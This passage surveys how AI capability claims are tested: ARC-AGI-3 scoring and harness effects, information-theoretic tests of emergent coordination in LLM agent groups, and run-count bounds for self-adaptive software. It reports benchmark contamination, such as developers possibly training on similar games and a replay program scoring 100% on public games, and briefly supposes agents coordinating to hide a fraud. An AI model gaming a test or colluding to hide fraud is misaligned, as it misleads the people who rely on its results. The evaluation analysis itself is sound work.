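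ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, 145 of the 342 recorded attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only 2 of the 14 who played bp35 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which is consistent with the share of attempts that succeeded.

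The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. Two people completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their two action counts. People who gave up on a level do not affect its baseline, so beating the baseline is harder than outperforming half of everyone who tried.

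The scoring rules were stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best player's performance and the maximum score for a level was 1. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026, partly because a player's lucky early choice could set an unreachable baseline. ARC Prize says scores rose by about half a percentage point.

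That is a large change when every model scores below 1%. At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, but in the revised paper Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. More generous rules can't lower the score of an identical run, so ARC Prize probably also changed some of the runs or settings.

### Keeping the games unseen

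ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 for a contest and uses the other 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, which creates a small risk that the semi-private games will leak. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

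Official scores never come from the public games, because anyone can study them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. A harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can create a less obvious problem. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying three of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35.

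Independent researchers can rarely use the hidden games, so *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar games, covers only the 25 public ones. One entrant in the 2026 contest told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

### What the harness contributes

The best official score rose quickly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9%, obtained with a different harness.

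In July, OpenAI had objected to the original harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so that limit allows about 40 grids at most, but a game can last for hundreds of actions.

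OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. The choice of games makes a large difference. In the original harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

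ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, every model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own method for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the results on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

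| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

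The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. Comparing scores at the same setting, the adapter added 36 points at max, 45 at high and 80 at low, where its effect was largest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. If "none" means no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the gain must come from how it handles the history of the game.

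ARC Prize reports one score per cell and no measure of spread, so the differences among the adapter's scores are too small to show that one setting is better than another. In the Standard harness, low reasoning did worse than no reasoning. The reason is unclear, and repeated runs would show whether this was chance.

The 62.7% score is the one directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's 7.8%. The widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives everyone the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use.

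OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument, but a model does need to remember what it has tried in order to learn during a game. An identical interface can also handicap models unequally if one developer trained its model to rely on saved reasoning and another did not. Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all customers and were not developed for the test. According to The Decoder, he responded to OpenAI's results by saying that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

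Even when the settings are reported, a tester would have to run Opus 5 and Astra in both kinds of harness, on the same hidden games, several times each, to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Opus 5 with tools for searching files and running code. This suggests that Opus 5 also gains a lot from its harness, but the company reported the score itself, and self-reported results on ARC-AGI-3 come from the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

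### What an action count leaves out

In the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calls this effectively human parity in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

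The comparison favours agents that think for a long time before they act. Human participants were paid for solving games, not for using fewer actions, and had about 20 minutes per game, so trying something quickly often made more sense for them than planning. Planning did not lower the agent's score, but it was expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human participant, before bonuses. A system that has to react within seconds, such as collision avoidance in an aircraft, could not take extra time to reduce its number of actions.

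The count also combines the actions used to learn the rules with those used to complete the level. Suppose a level takes at least 12 actions for a player who knows the rules, and the baseline is 20. One agent might learn the rules in 8 actions and finish in 12 more, while another learns them in 2 but needs 18 more to finish. Both take 20 actions and score 1. A second attempt at the same level, with the agent's memory intact, would give a rough estimate of how many actions went into learning.

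*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. People see a coloured picture, whereas the models receive the grid as text. ARC Prize maintains that perception does not limit leading models, because Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1% on the tr87 variant with the right harness. This result shows only that the model could read one game well enough, so some of the rise in scores may still come from better reading of grids.

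Records of how players learn can help separate these explanations. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects 144 successful runs by 64 people who thought aloud as they played the public games. The recordings can show when a player forms a wrong theory and what makes them drop it. They would make a poor baseline for efficiency because players were told to prioritise detailed commentary over speed.

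Even a perfect score would measure only part of adaptivity. New levels add mechanics, but what the agent has already learnt remains true, so the games do not test recovery from a change during operation, which the DARPA programmes did test. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real environments. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

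### When developers train for the format

Hiding the games prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which used static grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

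Practice on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 could teach a model to check which object it controls, what each key does and whether a counter is running down. These habits, which people who play video games also have, would save actions even in a hidden game with entirely new rules. But the score counts only actions taken during the test, so an agent that practised on a million similar games can get the same score as one that had never seen a game. By Chollet's idea of efficient learning, the second agent would be a much more efficient learner, because it reached that score without the practice.

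Anthropic developed Opus 5, the best-documented case, after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8, and ARC Prize attributes its score to stronger reasoning. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it scored 43.4, in a statistical tie with two other models. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

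Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though the results do not establish what data Anthropic used. They also come from a different test with its own scoring, so the two gains are not directly comparable in size. Testing models on games designed after their training ended, with different controls and a different display, would provide stronger evidence. If the new model beat its predecessor by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3 but barely beat it on those games, familiarity with the format would be the more likely explanation.

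## Testing for emergence in a group guessing game

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents one at a time. With a group, a tester also has to find out whether the agents form a coordinated whole or just work side by side. The crime counts from Emergence World were not enough to tell. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this question with a guessing game simple enough to analyse mathematically and short enough to repeat hundreds of times.

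Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's numbers or find out how many are playing. After each round they all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". The game comes from research on people, who reliably solve it by settling into different roles.

### Why identical guesses fail

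A lone player could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. Ten agents that all search this way usually fail, because ten identical guesses can only add up to a multiple of ten. Suppose the target is 247. All ten guess 25, and the total of 250 is too high. They try 12, and 120 is too low. A few rounds later they reach 24, and 240 is also too low, so they go back to 25 and start to oscillate. The group would win if seven agents guessed 25 and three guessed 24, but no agent knows which of the two numbers to choose.

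Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 groups for each combination of 13 group sizes (3 to 15) and 11 temperatures (0 to 1). Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, and the odds were about 50% higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0. Randomness probably helps because it makes otherwise identical agents choose different numbers. This also means a group can win by luck, without coordinating.

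The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to start with binary search. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement the group.

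### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Riedl's tests use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Both are in bits. If Y is a fair coin toss, H(Y) is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 bit if X is a copy of the toss and 0 if X is an unrelated toss. If X matches Y 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

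When two sources provide information about Y, their joint total does not show what each contributes. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, therefore split it into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

Redundant information is available from either source. Unique information is available from only one of them. Synergistic information is available only from both together.

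Two simple cases show the extremes. In the first, X₁ and X₂ are random bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only X₁ has even odds of guessing Y, so I(X₁; Y) = 0, and likewise for X₂. Someone who knows both bits knows Y exactly, so the total is 1 bit. Since no part can be negative, the redundant and unique parts are all 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

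In the second case, X₁, X₂ and Y are copies of one random bit. Each source alone provides 1 bit about Y, and the two together also provide only 1 bit. The second source adds nothing to the first, so unique₂ and the synergy are both 0. By symmetry, unique₁ is also 0, so the whole bit is redundancy.

Most cases are less clear-cut, because the three equations have four unknowns. A tester has to define one of the parts separately, usually the redundancy. Williams and Beer take each outcome of Y, find the smallest amount of information that either source provides about it, and average these minimums over all outcomes. A simpler rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Riedl used Williams and Beer's measure for the main results and the simpler one as a check.

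### Three tests

The tests build on a theory in *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020). In this theory, a feature of a whole system is emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can have such a feature if and only if the present states of its parts contain synergistic information about their joint future. A tester can therefore look for synergy without first deciding what the emergent feature is.

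Riedl's first test, emergence capacity, applies this result to pairs of agents. Riedl converts each guess to its deviation from an equal share of the target. With ten agents and a target of 247, the equal share is 24.7, so a guess of 30 becomes +5.3. Riedl then sorts the deviations into two categories, low and high. For agents i and j, the sources are their categories in one round, and the outcome Y is the combination of their categories in the next. The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs (45 in a group of ten). The test cannot detect synergy that appears only when three or more agents are considered together.

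The second test, the practical criterion, covers the whole group but requires the tester to choose a group-level variable V. Riedl uses the group error, the total of the guesses minus the target:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the group's error predicts its own next value. The sum measures how well each agent's guess predicts that value on its own. V is calculated from the guesses, so it cannot contain more information about the next round than all the guesses together. With two agents, the score is therefore at most

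(redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic) − (redundant + unique₁) − (redundant + unique₂) = synergistic − redundant

A positive score means there is synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that holds it. In the copied-bit example, both agents hold the same bit, V equals that bit, and V keeps its value in the next round. The first term is 1 and each agent's term is 1, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. With ten copies, it is 1 − 10 = −9.

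Redundancy can also hide synergy. Suppose ten agents share one bit, and each also holds a private random bit. V consists of the shared bit and the parity of the private bits (whether the number of ones is even or odd), and both carry over to the next round. V predicts 2 bits of its own future, but each agent alone predicts the shared bit, so the score is 2 − 10 = −8 despite 1 bit of synergy. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding back the information that all n agents share, multiplied by n − 1. Here the correction is 9 × 1, which raises the score to 1. In the ten-copy example, it raises the score from −9 to 0. The original criterion works with any accepted definition of redundancy, but the corrected one requires the tester to choose a definition.

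In the triplet test, Riedl calculates how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the next group error, I₃, then subtracts what the most informative pair among them reveals:

G₃ = I₃ − the largest I₂

If the next error depends on the parity of three random bits, no pair of bits helps predict it but all three together determine it, so G₃ is 1. If the three bits are copies of one bit, any pair predicts the error as well as all three do, so G₃ is 0. A positive G₃ does not prove synergy, because the third agent may simply contribute unique information.

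### Making the groups comparable

Each test needs a null model, because even unrelated guesses can appear to contain information about one another. Riedl builds null models by shuffling the recorded guesses in two ways. One method swaps guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's total the same but leaves no agent with a consistent role, so if an agent's habit of guessing low matters, the score should change. The other rearranges the rounds, which breaks the connection between one round and the next. The p-value is the share of shuffled versions that score at least as high as the real game.

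Groups also play for different lengths of time, because a game ends when the group wins. Failing groups have more time to develop synergy, which could make synergy look like a cause of failure. To avoid this when relating synergy to success, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups finished earlier and had no ten-round score. Leaving them out without any adjustment would have over-represented difficult targets, so Riedl gave more weight to the remaining groups whose targets were similar in difficulty to those of the missing groups. For example, if only half the groups with a certain kind of target reached round ten, each group that did would count twice.

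Short games also distort the measurements. Ten rounds provide only nine steps from one round to the next, which the emergence-capacity test sorts into 16 possible combinations. Many combinations never occur, and chance patterns look like information. With N steps and two categories per variable, two unrelated variables have an apparent mutual information of about 0.72/N bits on average, or 0.05 bits for 15 steps. This error inflates the synergy between pairs but lowers the practical criterion, which subtracts ten inflated terms from one. With 15 steps and no real connection, the criterion would be about −0.4.

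Riedl smooths the estimates and then subtracts the median score of the shuffled versions from the real score. If a group scores −0.3 and its shuffled versions have a median of −0.5, its corrected score is +0.2. This is a fair way to compare groups, but the proof that a positive score requires synergy applies only to the original score, which in this example is −0.3. The highest corrected score was about 4.9 bits. A variable with two categories cannot produce an original score above 1 bit, so most of the 4.9 must have come from subtracting a very negative shuffled score. Riedl's table gives only corrected scores.

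Using only two categories can also make the practical criterion's score positive without synergy, because the group's total can contain information that the categories do not. For example, an agent that guesses 5 in one round and 20 in the next may be "low" both times, but it has changed the total by 15. Riedl repeated the tests with three categories, which reduces this problem, and got similar results on the practical criterion.

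### Results for the three prompts

A low p-value in this table means that the corrected scores were above zero more consistently than chance would explain.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃, information from three agents (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
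| G₃, gain over the best pair | slightly above 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The control groups, which had the plain prompt, showed clear signs of synergy on both of the first two tests, but the guesses of three agents together were almost no help in predicting the group's next error. Riedl concludes that their synergy was not directed at the goal. In groups whose agents were told to think about the others, the guesses of three agents did help predict the error, but those of the best pair predicted it about as well. Riedl therefore attributes the predictability to agreement between pairs of agents.

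Riedl describes the effect of the third prompt as a shift from chaos to stability. However, a group stuck between "too high" and "too low" is also predictable without making progress, and the three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates. The third prompt included an instruction to complement the group, so the complementary behaviour was partly specified. The prompt did not specify which agents should guess high and which should guess low, so this division of roles is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. Groups with personas had more agents with consistently different guessing habits than the control groups, and groups with the third prompt had more still.

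The evidence from the practical criterion is weaker than its p-values suggest. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the result was highly significant when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups. This could happen if many groups lean slightly in the same direction. But the combined test is also very sensitive to extreme values. If none of the 200 shuffled versions reaches the real score, the p-value can be recorded as exactly zero, and a single zero would make the combined result significant. A plot of all 600 p-values would show which explanation is right. When Riedl used only the first ten rounds, the combined result was significant only for the third prompt (p = 0.028).

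The conclusion about emergence capacity depends on the null model. When the analysis used three categories and removed each agent's steady trend over time, the plain and persona groups had significant synergy and the third set did not (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead compared the guesses with those of simulated agents that follow binary search exactly, only the third set had significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second test stricter, which is reasonable because it removes the oscillation that the game causes. Still, because the result reverses with the choice of null model, it needs confirmation in new groups, with the null model chosen in advance.

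Individual habits could also produce some of the measured synergy. Suppose two agents never interact, and each has a 90% chance of staying in its current category, low or high, at each step. Each agent's present state provides 0.53 bits about the pair's next state, and the two together provide 1.06 bits. Under both redundancy measures that Riedl used, 0.53 bits of this are redundant, which leaves 0.53 bits of measured synergy.

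A null model that shifts one agent's whole sequence of guesses forwards or backwards in time would catch this mistake. The shift keeps the agent's habits intact, so the false synergy remains and the real game does not stand out from the shifted version. Riedl mentions such a null model, but according to the appendix, the one used for the corrected scores moves the rounds of all agents together in blocks of two. This breaks up habits as well as interaction. In the example, it would reduce the synergy to about 0.14 bits, so the unconnected agents would wrongly appear to pass.

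Shared feedback is another possible source of synergy, since all the agents react to the same message. A tester could record the feedback from one group and play it back to ten new agents, regardless of what they guess. These agents would get realistic feedback but could not influence one another. If the synergy remained, interaction would not be needed to explain it.

### Synergy and success

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the two together did (p = 0.014). Synergy multiplied the odds of winning by a factor that grew 27% with each additional unit of redundancy. The earlier example suggests why a group might need both. To reach 247, all ten agents have to stay close to 25, which requires similar behaviour, but some have to guess 24, which requires different behaviour.

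This is a correlation, because Riedl assigned prompts to groups at random but could not assign synergy. Riedl controlled for target difficulty, but other differences between groups could still explain the link. A further test of whether the third prompt increased success by increasing synergy gave p = 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, though Riedl calls the effect significant in the appendix. That explanation also fits poorly with the emergence-capacity results for complete games, where the third prompt had the fewest groups with significant synergy.

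Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents won 60% of games with the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the third prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, won 11%, 14% and 5.5%, and most of its groups kept oscillating. The Llama groups still showed some synergy on the emergence-capacity test, so a positive result does not mean a group can do the task.

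Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, failed in an unusual way. When 8 had been too low and 9 too high, some agents repeatedly reread the instructions because their reasoning did not allow for possible changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it, so the Qwen3 results come from a slightly different prompt.

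### Must emergent behaviour contain synergy?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general rule that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply it to groups of agents, and also to the internal parts of language models and to people working with AI. They argue that without such a rule, researchers who claim that a system is "more than the sum of its parts" may mean different things, and nobody can compare or dispute their claims. Riedl ran the guessing-game experiment and Rosas helped develop the theory behind its tests, so their paper is not an independent assessment of either.

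The rule makes claims easier to test, but it defines emergence differently from the sense used so far, which is behaviour of the whole that nobody specified for any part. A circuit that computes an exclusive-or has a full bit of synergy, although an engineer designed it to do that. Conversely, once agents in the naming game have settled on a shared name, you can tell the group's choice from any one of them, so the information is redundant, even though nobody told the group to adopt a convention. Synergy is therefore useful evidence about how a group's behaviour depends on its parts, but a tester still has to compare that behaviour with the specification.

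Synergy also does not show whether the behaviour is wanted. Agents that divide up the work of hiding a fraud could have the same score as agents that divide up the search for a target. Riedl and Rosas partly address this by requiring information about a task-relevant outcome, but the tester chooses that outcome.

The choice of V can decide the result. In one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, each bit in a system looks random, but the parity of all the bits tends to carry over from one step to the next. With two bits and a parity that always carries over, the practical criterion gives 1 bit if V is the parity but only 0.07 bits if V is whether both bits are 1, so a tester who chose the latter would see almost no emergence. Riedl checked the guessing-game results with a second group-level variable, the weighted combination of guesses that varies most.

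Researchers also disagree about how to measure redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture the concept and proposes another. The disagreement affects even simple cases. Suppose Y is 1 when two random bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Together the two bits provide 0.81 bits of information about Y, and each alone provides 0.31. If redundancy is the smaller individual amount, the synergy is 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas describe an alternative that defines synergy as the most information someone could reveal about Y without revealing anything about either bit, which gives 0.31 bits.

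Larger groups are harder to analyse. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues show that one well-defined decomposition for two sources cannot be extended to more sources without some parts becoming negative (*Reconsidering unique information*, 2014). The number of parts also grows so quickly that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources. For groups of ten, testers therefore have to rely on pairs, triplets or summary scores.

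Riedl and Rosas acknowledge most of these problems and propose a 14-item checklist for reporting synergy, including the parts, the outcome, the time step, the redundancy measure, the null model and the random seeds. They also recommend testing the software on cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or and the copied bit. The checklist would have helped with the guessing game, because their summary of the experiment names the simpler redundancy measure, whereas the original paper used Williams and Beer's for its main results.

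Raw scores from two systems may not be comparable, even when the methods are identical. A group whose guesses vary widely has more information to divide up than one whose guesses barely change, so it can have more synergy without being better coordinated. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by scaling each result against a null model of the system, and demonstrates the method on simulated systems and brain scans.

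### Other formal definitions

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence compares a detailed description of a system with a simplified one. For example, a system might have four states, where A, B and C each lead to A, B or C with equal probability, and D always leads back to D. If the system starts in each state equally often, its present state provides 0.81 bits of information about the next. Merging A, B and C into one state leaves two states, each of which always leads back to itself. If the system starts in each of these equally often, its present state provides 1 bit. The simplified description is more informative, which Hoel counts as emergence.

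The gain comes entirely from changing how often the system starts in each state. If the merged state kept its original 75% share, the simplified description would also provide 0.81 bits. Rosas and colleagues, who propose a rival measure, object that Hoel's approach can count transitions that the real system never makes, and that it requires knowing the exact probability of every transition. Ten agents with 51 possible guesses each can produce about 10¹⁷ combinations in a single round, so a tester could not estimate those probabilities from 600 games without simplifying the system first.

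Claudia Szabo and Yong Meng Teo define weak emergence by comparing sets of states instead of amounts of information. A state is emergent if the agents can reach it when they interact but not when their separate behaviours are merely combined. This definition suits the simulated rescue robots, which could free some survivors only by digging together. It is less useful for the guessing game because, at a temperature of 1, separate agents might produce any combination of numbers by chance. Interaction could therefore make a winning combination much more likely without making any new combination possible.

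## How many random runs a claim about self-adaptive software needs

Riedl could compare 600 guessing games because every game began with new agents that remembered nothing. Self-adaptive software, by contrast, keeps what it has learnt from one task to the next. Its adaptation layer monitors how well the software is working and changes its settings. A shuffled null model can show whether a pattern is stronger than chance would produce, but someone deciding whether to release such software also needs to know how badly it might perform and how many runs it takes to find out.

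### Why one run supports little

Mandrioli and Maggio (2020), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, tested the Tele Assistance Service, a simulated system that monitors elderly people with chronic diseases. It sends each patient's readings to an analysis service, which may lead to a new drug dose or an ambulance. Several providers offer each service, and some sometimes fail, so the adaptation layer has to choose among them. The layer gives each provider a weight that starts at 1, rises by 50 after a success, falls by 50 after a failure and stays between 1 and 1,000. It picks providers at random in proportion to their weights.

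Suppose provider A has handled four requests and provider B none. Their weights are 201 and 1, so the next request goes to A with probability 201/202, or 99.5%. If B had handled those four requests instead, the next one would almost certainly go to B. The system's response therefore depends on its history as well as the request, and a single run covers only one history.

### A bound from the worst run

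In Mandrioli and Maggio's method, the tester draws scenarios at random, runs the system in each and records one number per run, such as the average number of attempts a request needs. The tester then keeps the worst result and calculates how often a new run could be worse. The calculation comes from scenario theory, which engineers developed to design control systems that work under uncertainty.

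Let ε be the share of worse runs that the tester is willing to accept. Among all possible runs, some level of performance separates the worst ε from the rest. The recorded worst result is too optimistic if it is better than that level, because more than ε of all runs would then be worse than the record. This can happen only if every run in the test missed the worst ε. One run misses it with probability 1 − ε, so N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N. To keep this risk at or below β, the tester needs

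(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = β = 0.05, the result is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. The tester can then claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of new runs would be worse than the worst of the 59. For ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million, the tester needs 1,375 runs.

| Accepted share of worse runs (ε) | Runs for β = 0.05 | Runs for β = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 270 |
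| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |

Increasing confidence by reducing β from one in 20 to one in a million takes less than five times as many runs, whereas reducing ε to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many.

The bound limits how often a run will be worse than the worst one so far, but not how much worse it will be. After 59 runs, there is an even chance that another 59 will include a worse result, because the worst of all 118 is equally likely to be in either set.

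The formula works for any distribution of results, but the runs must be independent, and their scenarios must come from the same distribution as the conditions the software meets in use. The software must start every run in the same state, or in a state drawn at random in the same way each time. The tester also has to fix N in advance and keep every result, because restarting the count after each bad run would make almost any system look good.

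### Three systems under test

An extended study with the same title, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), reports 500 runs of the Tele Assistance Service. The random inputs were the number and type of requests and the availability and reliability of the providers. In the worst run, a request needed 2.081 attempts on average. With ε = 0.02, β is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004, so Mandrioli and Maggio claim with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of runs will average no more than 2.081 attempts per request.

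The worst result after 225 runs was 1.848, and run 226 raised it to 2.081. This shows how much the worst result can depend on a single run, though it is consistent with the bound a tester would have calculated after 225 runs, which allows a small share of worse runs. A tester who wants a steadier figure can use the second-worst result instead, but then needs 93 runs rather than 59 to be 95% confident that at most 5% of runs would be worse.

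The second system, a video encoder, adjusts its settings after each frame to keep the picture sharp and the file small. Mandrioli and Maggio used 160 sports videos uploaded to YouTube as the scenarios. The third system directs simulated cars around congested streets. They ran it 300 times with its adaptation strategy and 300 times without, varying the number of cars, the starting points and destinations, the drivers' preferences and the cars' acceleration and braking. They kept the same street map because a city that installed the software would not change its streets, so the bound applies only to that map.

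A sample of the videos can easily miss something important. Suppose a company tests the encoder's "greedy" strategy on every resolution in the set except 1080p and finds a worst size error of about 25,000 bytes per frame. The company then buys 1080p cameras and assumes the result still applies, since it has tested both higher and lower resolutions. But on the 1080p videos the worst error is about 35,000 bytes, 40% more. More runs at the other resolutions would have increased the company's confidence without revealing the problem.

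### Averages and extreme values

Mandrioli and Maggio compare their method with two older ones. One is Monte Carlo sampling, which they use to estimate the average result from random runs. For the Tele Assistance Service, 25 runs were enough to estimate the average at around 1.45 attempts. But an average gives little information about bad runs, and Mandrioli and Maggio object that nobody can say in general how many runs a reliable estimate needs.

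The objection is too broad. A tester can set a limit in advance, say two attempts per request, and count how many random runs exceed it. Standard confidence intervals for such a count are valid for any distribution of results. If none of 59 runs exceeds the limit, the same formula as before gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of all runs would exceed it. Scenario theory is more useful when nobody knows what limit to set, because it derives the limit from the runs.

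The other method, extreme value theory, fits a curve to the worst results and uses it to estimate the chance of even worse ones. Unlike the scenario bound, it can estimate how bad a future run might be. But the estimate depends on how many results the tester treats as extreme. The estimated chance of needing more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92% using the 100 worst of the 500 runs and 0.37% using the 25 worst. Mandrioli and Maggio point out that the theory gives no general rule for choosing how many to use.

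### Comparing adaptation strategies

The encoder experiment compared four strategies on the same 160 videos. The baseline picked settings at random. Predictive control used a model to calculate the settings for the next frame. The integral strategy raised or lowered the picture quality by a fixed step after each frame, depending on the frame's size. The greedy strategy used the best settings found so far 80% of the time and tried random ones otherwise. Lower values in the table are better.

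| Strategy | Quality error, average | Quality error, worst | Size error in bytes, average | Size error in bytes, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.071 | 0.325 | 8,806 | 82,488 |
| Predictive control | 0.14 | 0.457 | 492 | 8,718 |
| Integral | 0.032 | 0.169 | 126,373 | 992,342 |
| Greedy | 0.014 | 0.178 | 1,885 | 35,191 |

(Mandrioli and Maggio print two averages for predictive control's quality error, 0.1145 and 0.1445. The second fits their averages for each resolution.)

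With 160 videos and ε = 0.03, β is 0.008, so each worst value is a bound with 99.2% confidence. Mandrioli and Maggio consider the comparison fair because the same ε and β apply to every strategy. They prefer the greedy strategy, which kept both errors fairly low. That is a sensible choice, but the 99.2% confidence applies to each bound separately, not to the choice of strategy. The table contains eight such bounds, so the chance that at least one is too optimistic could be as high as 6%.

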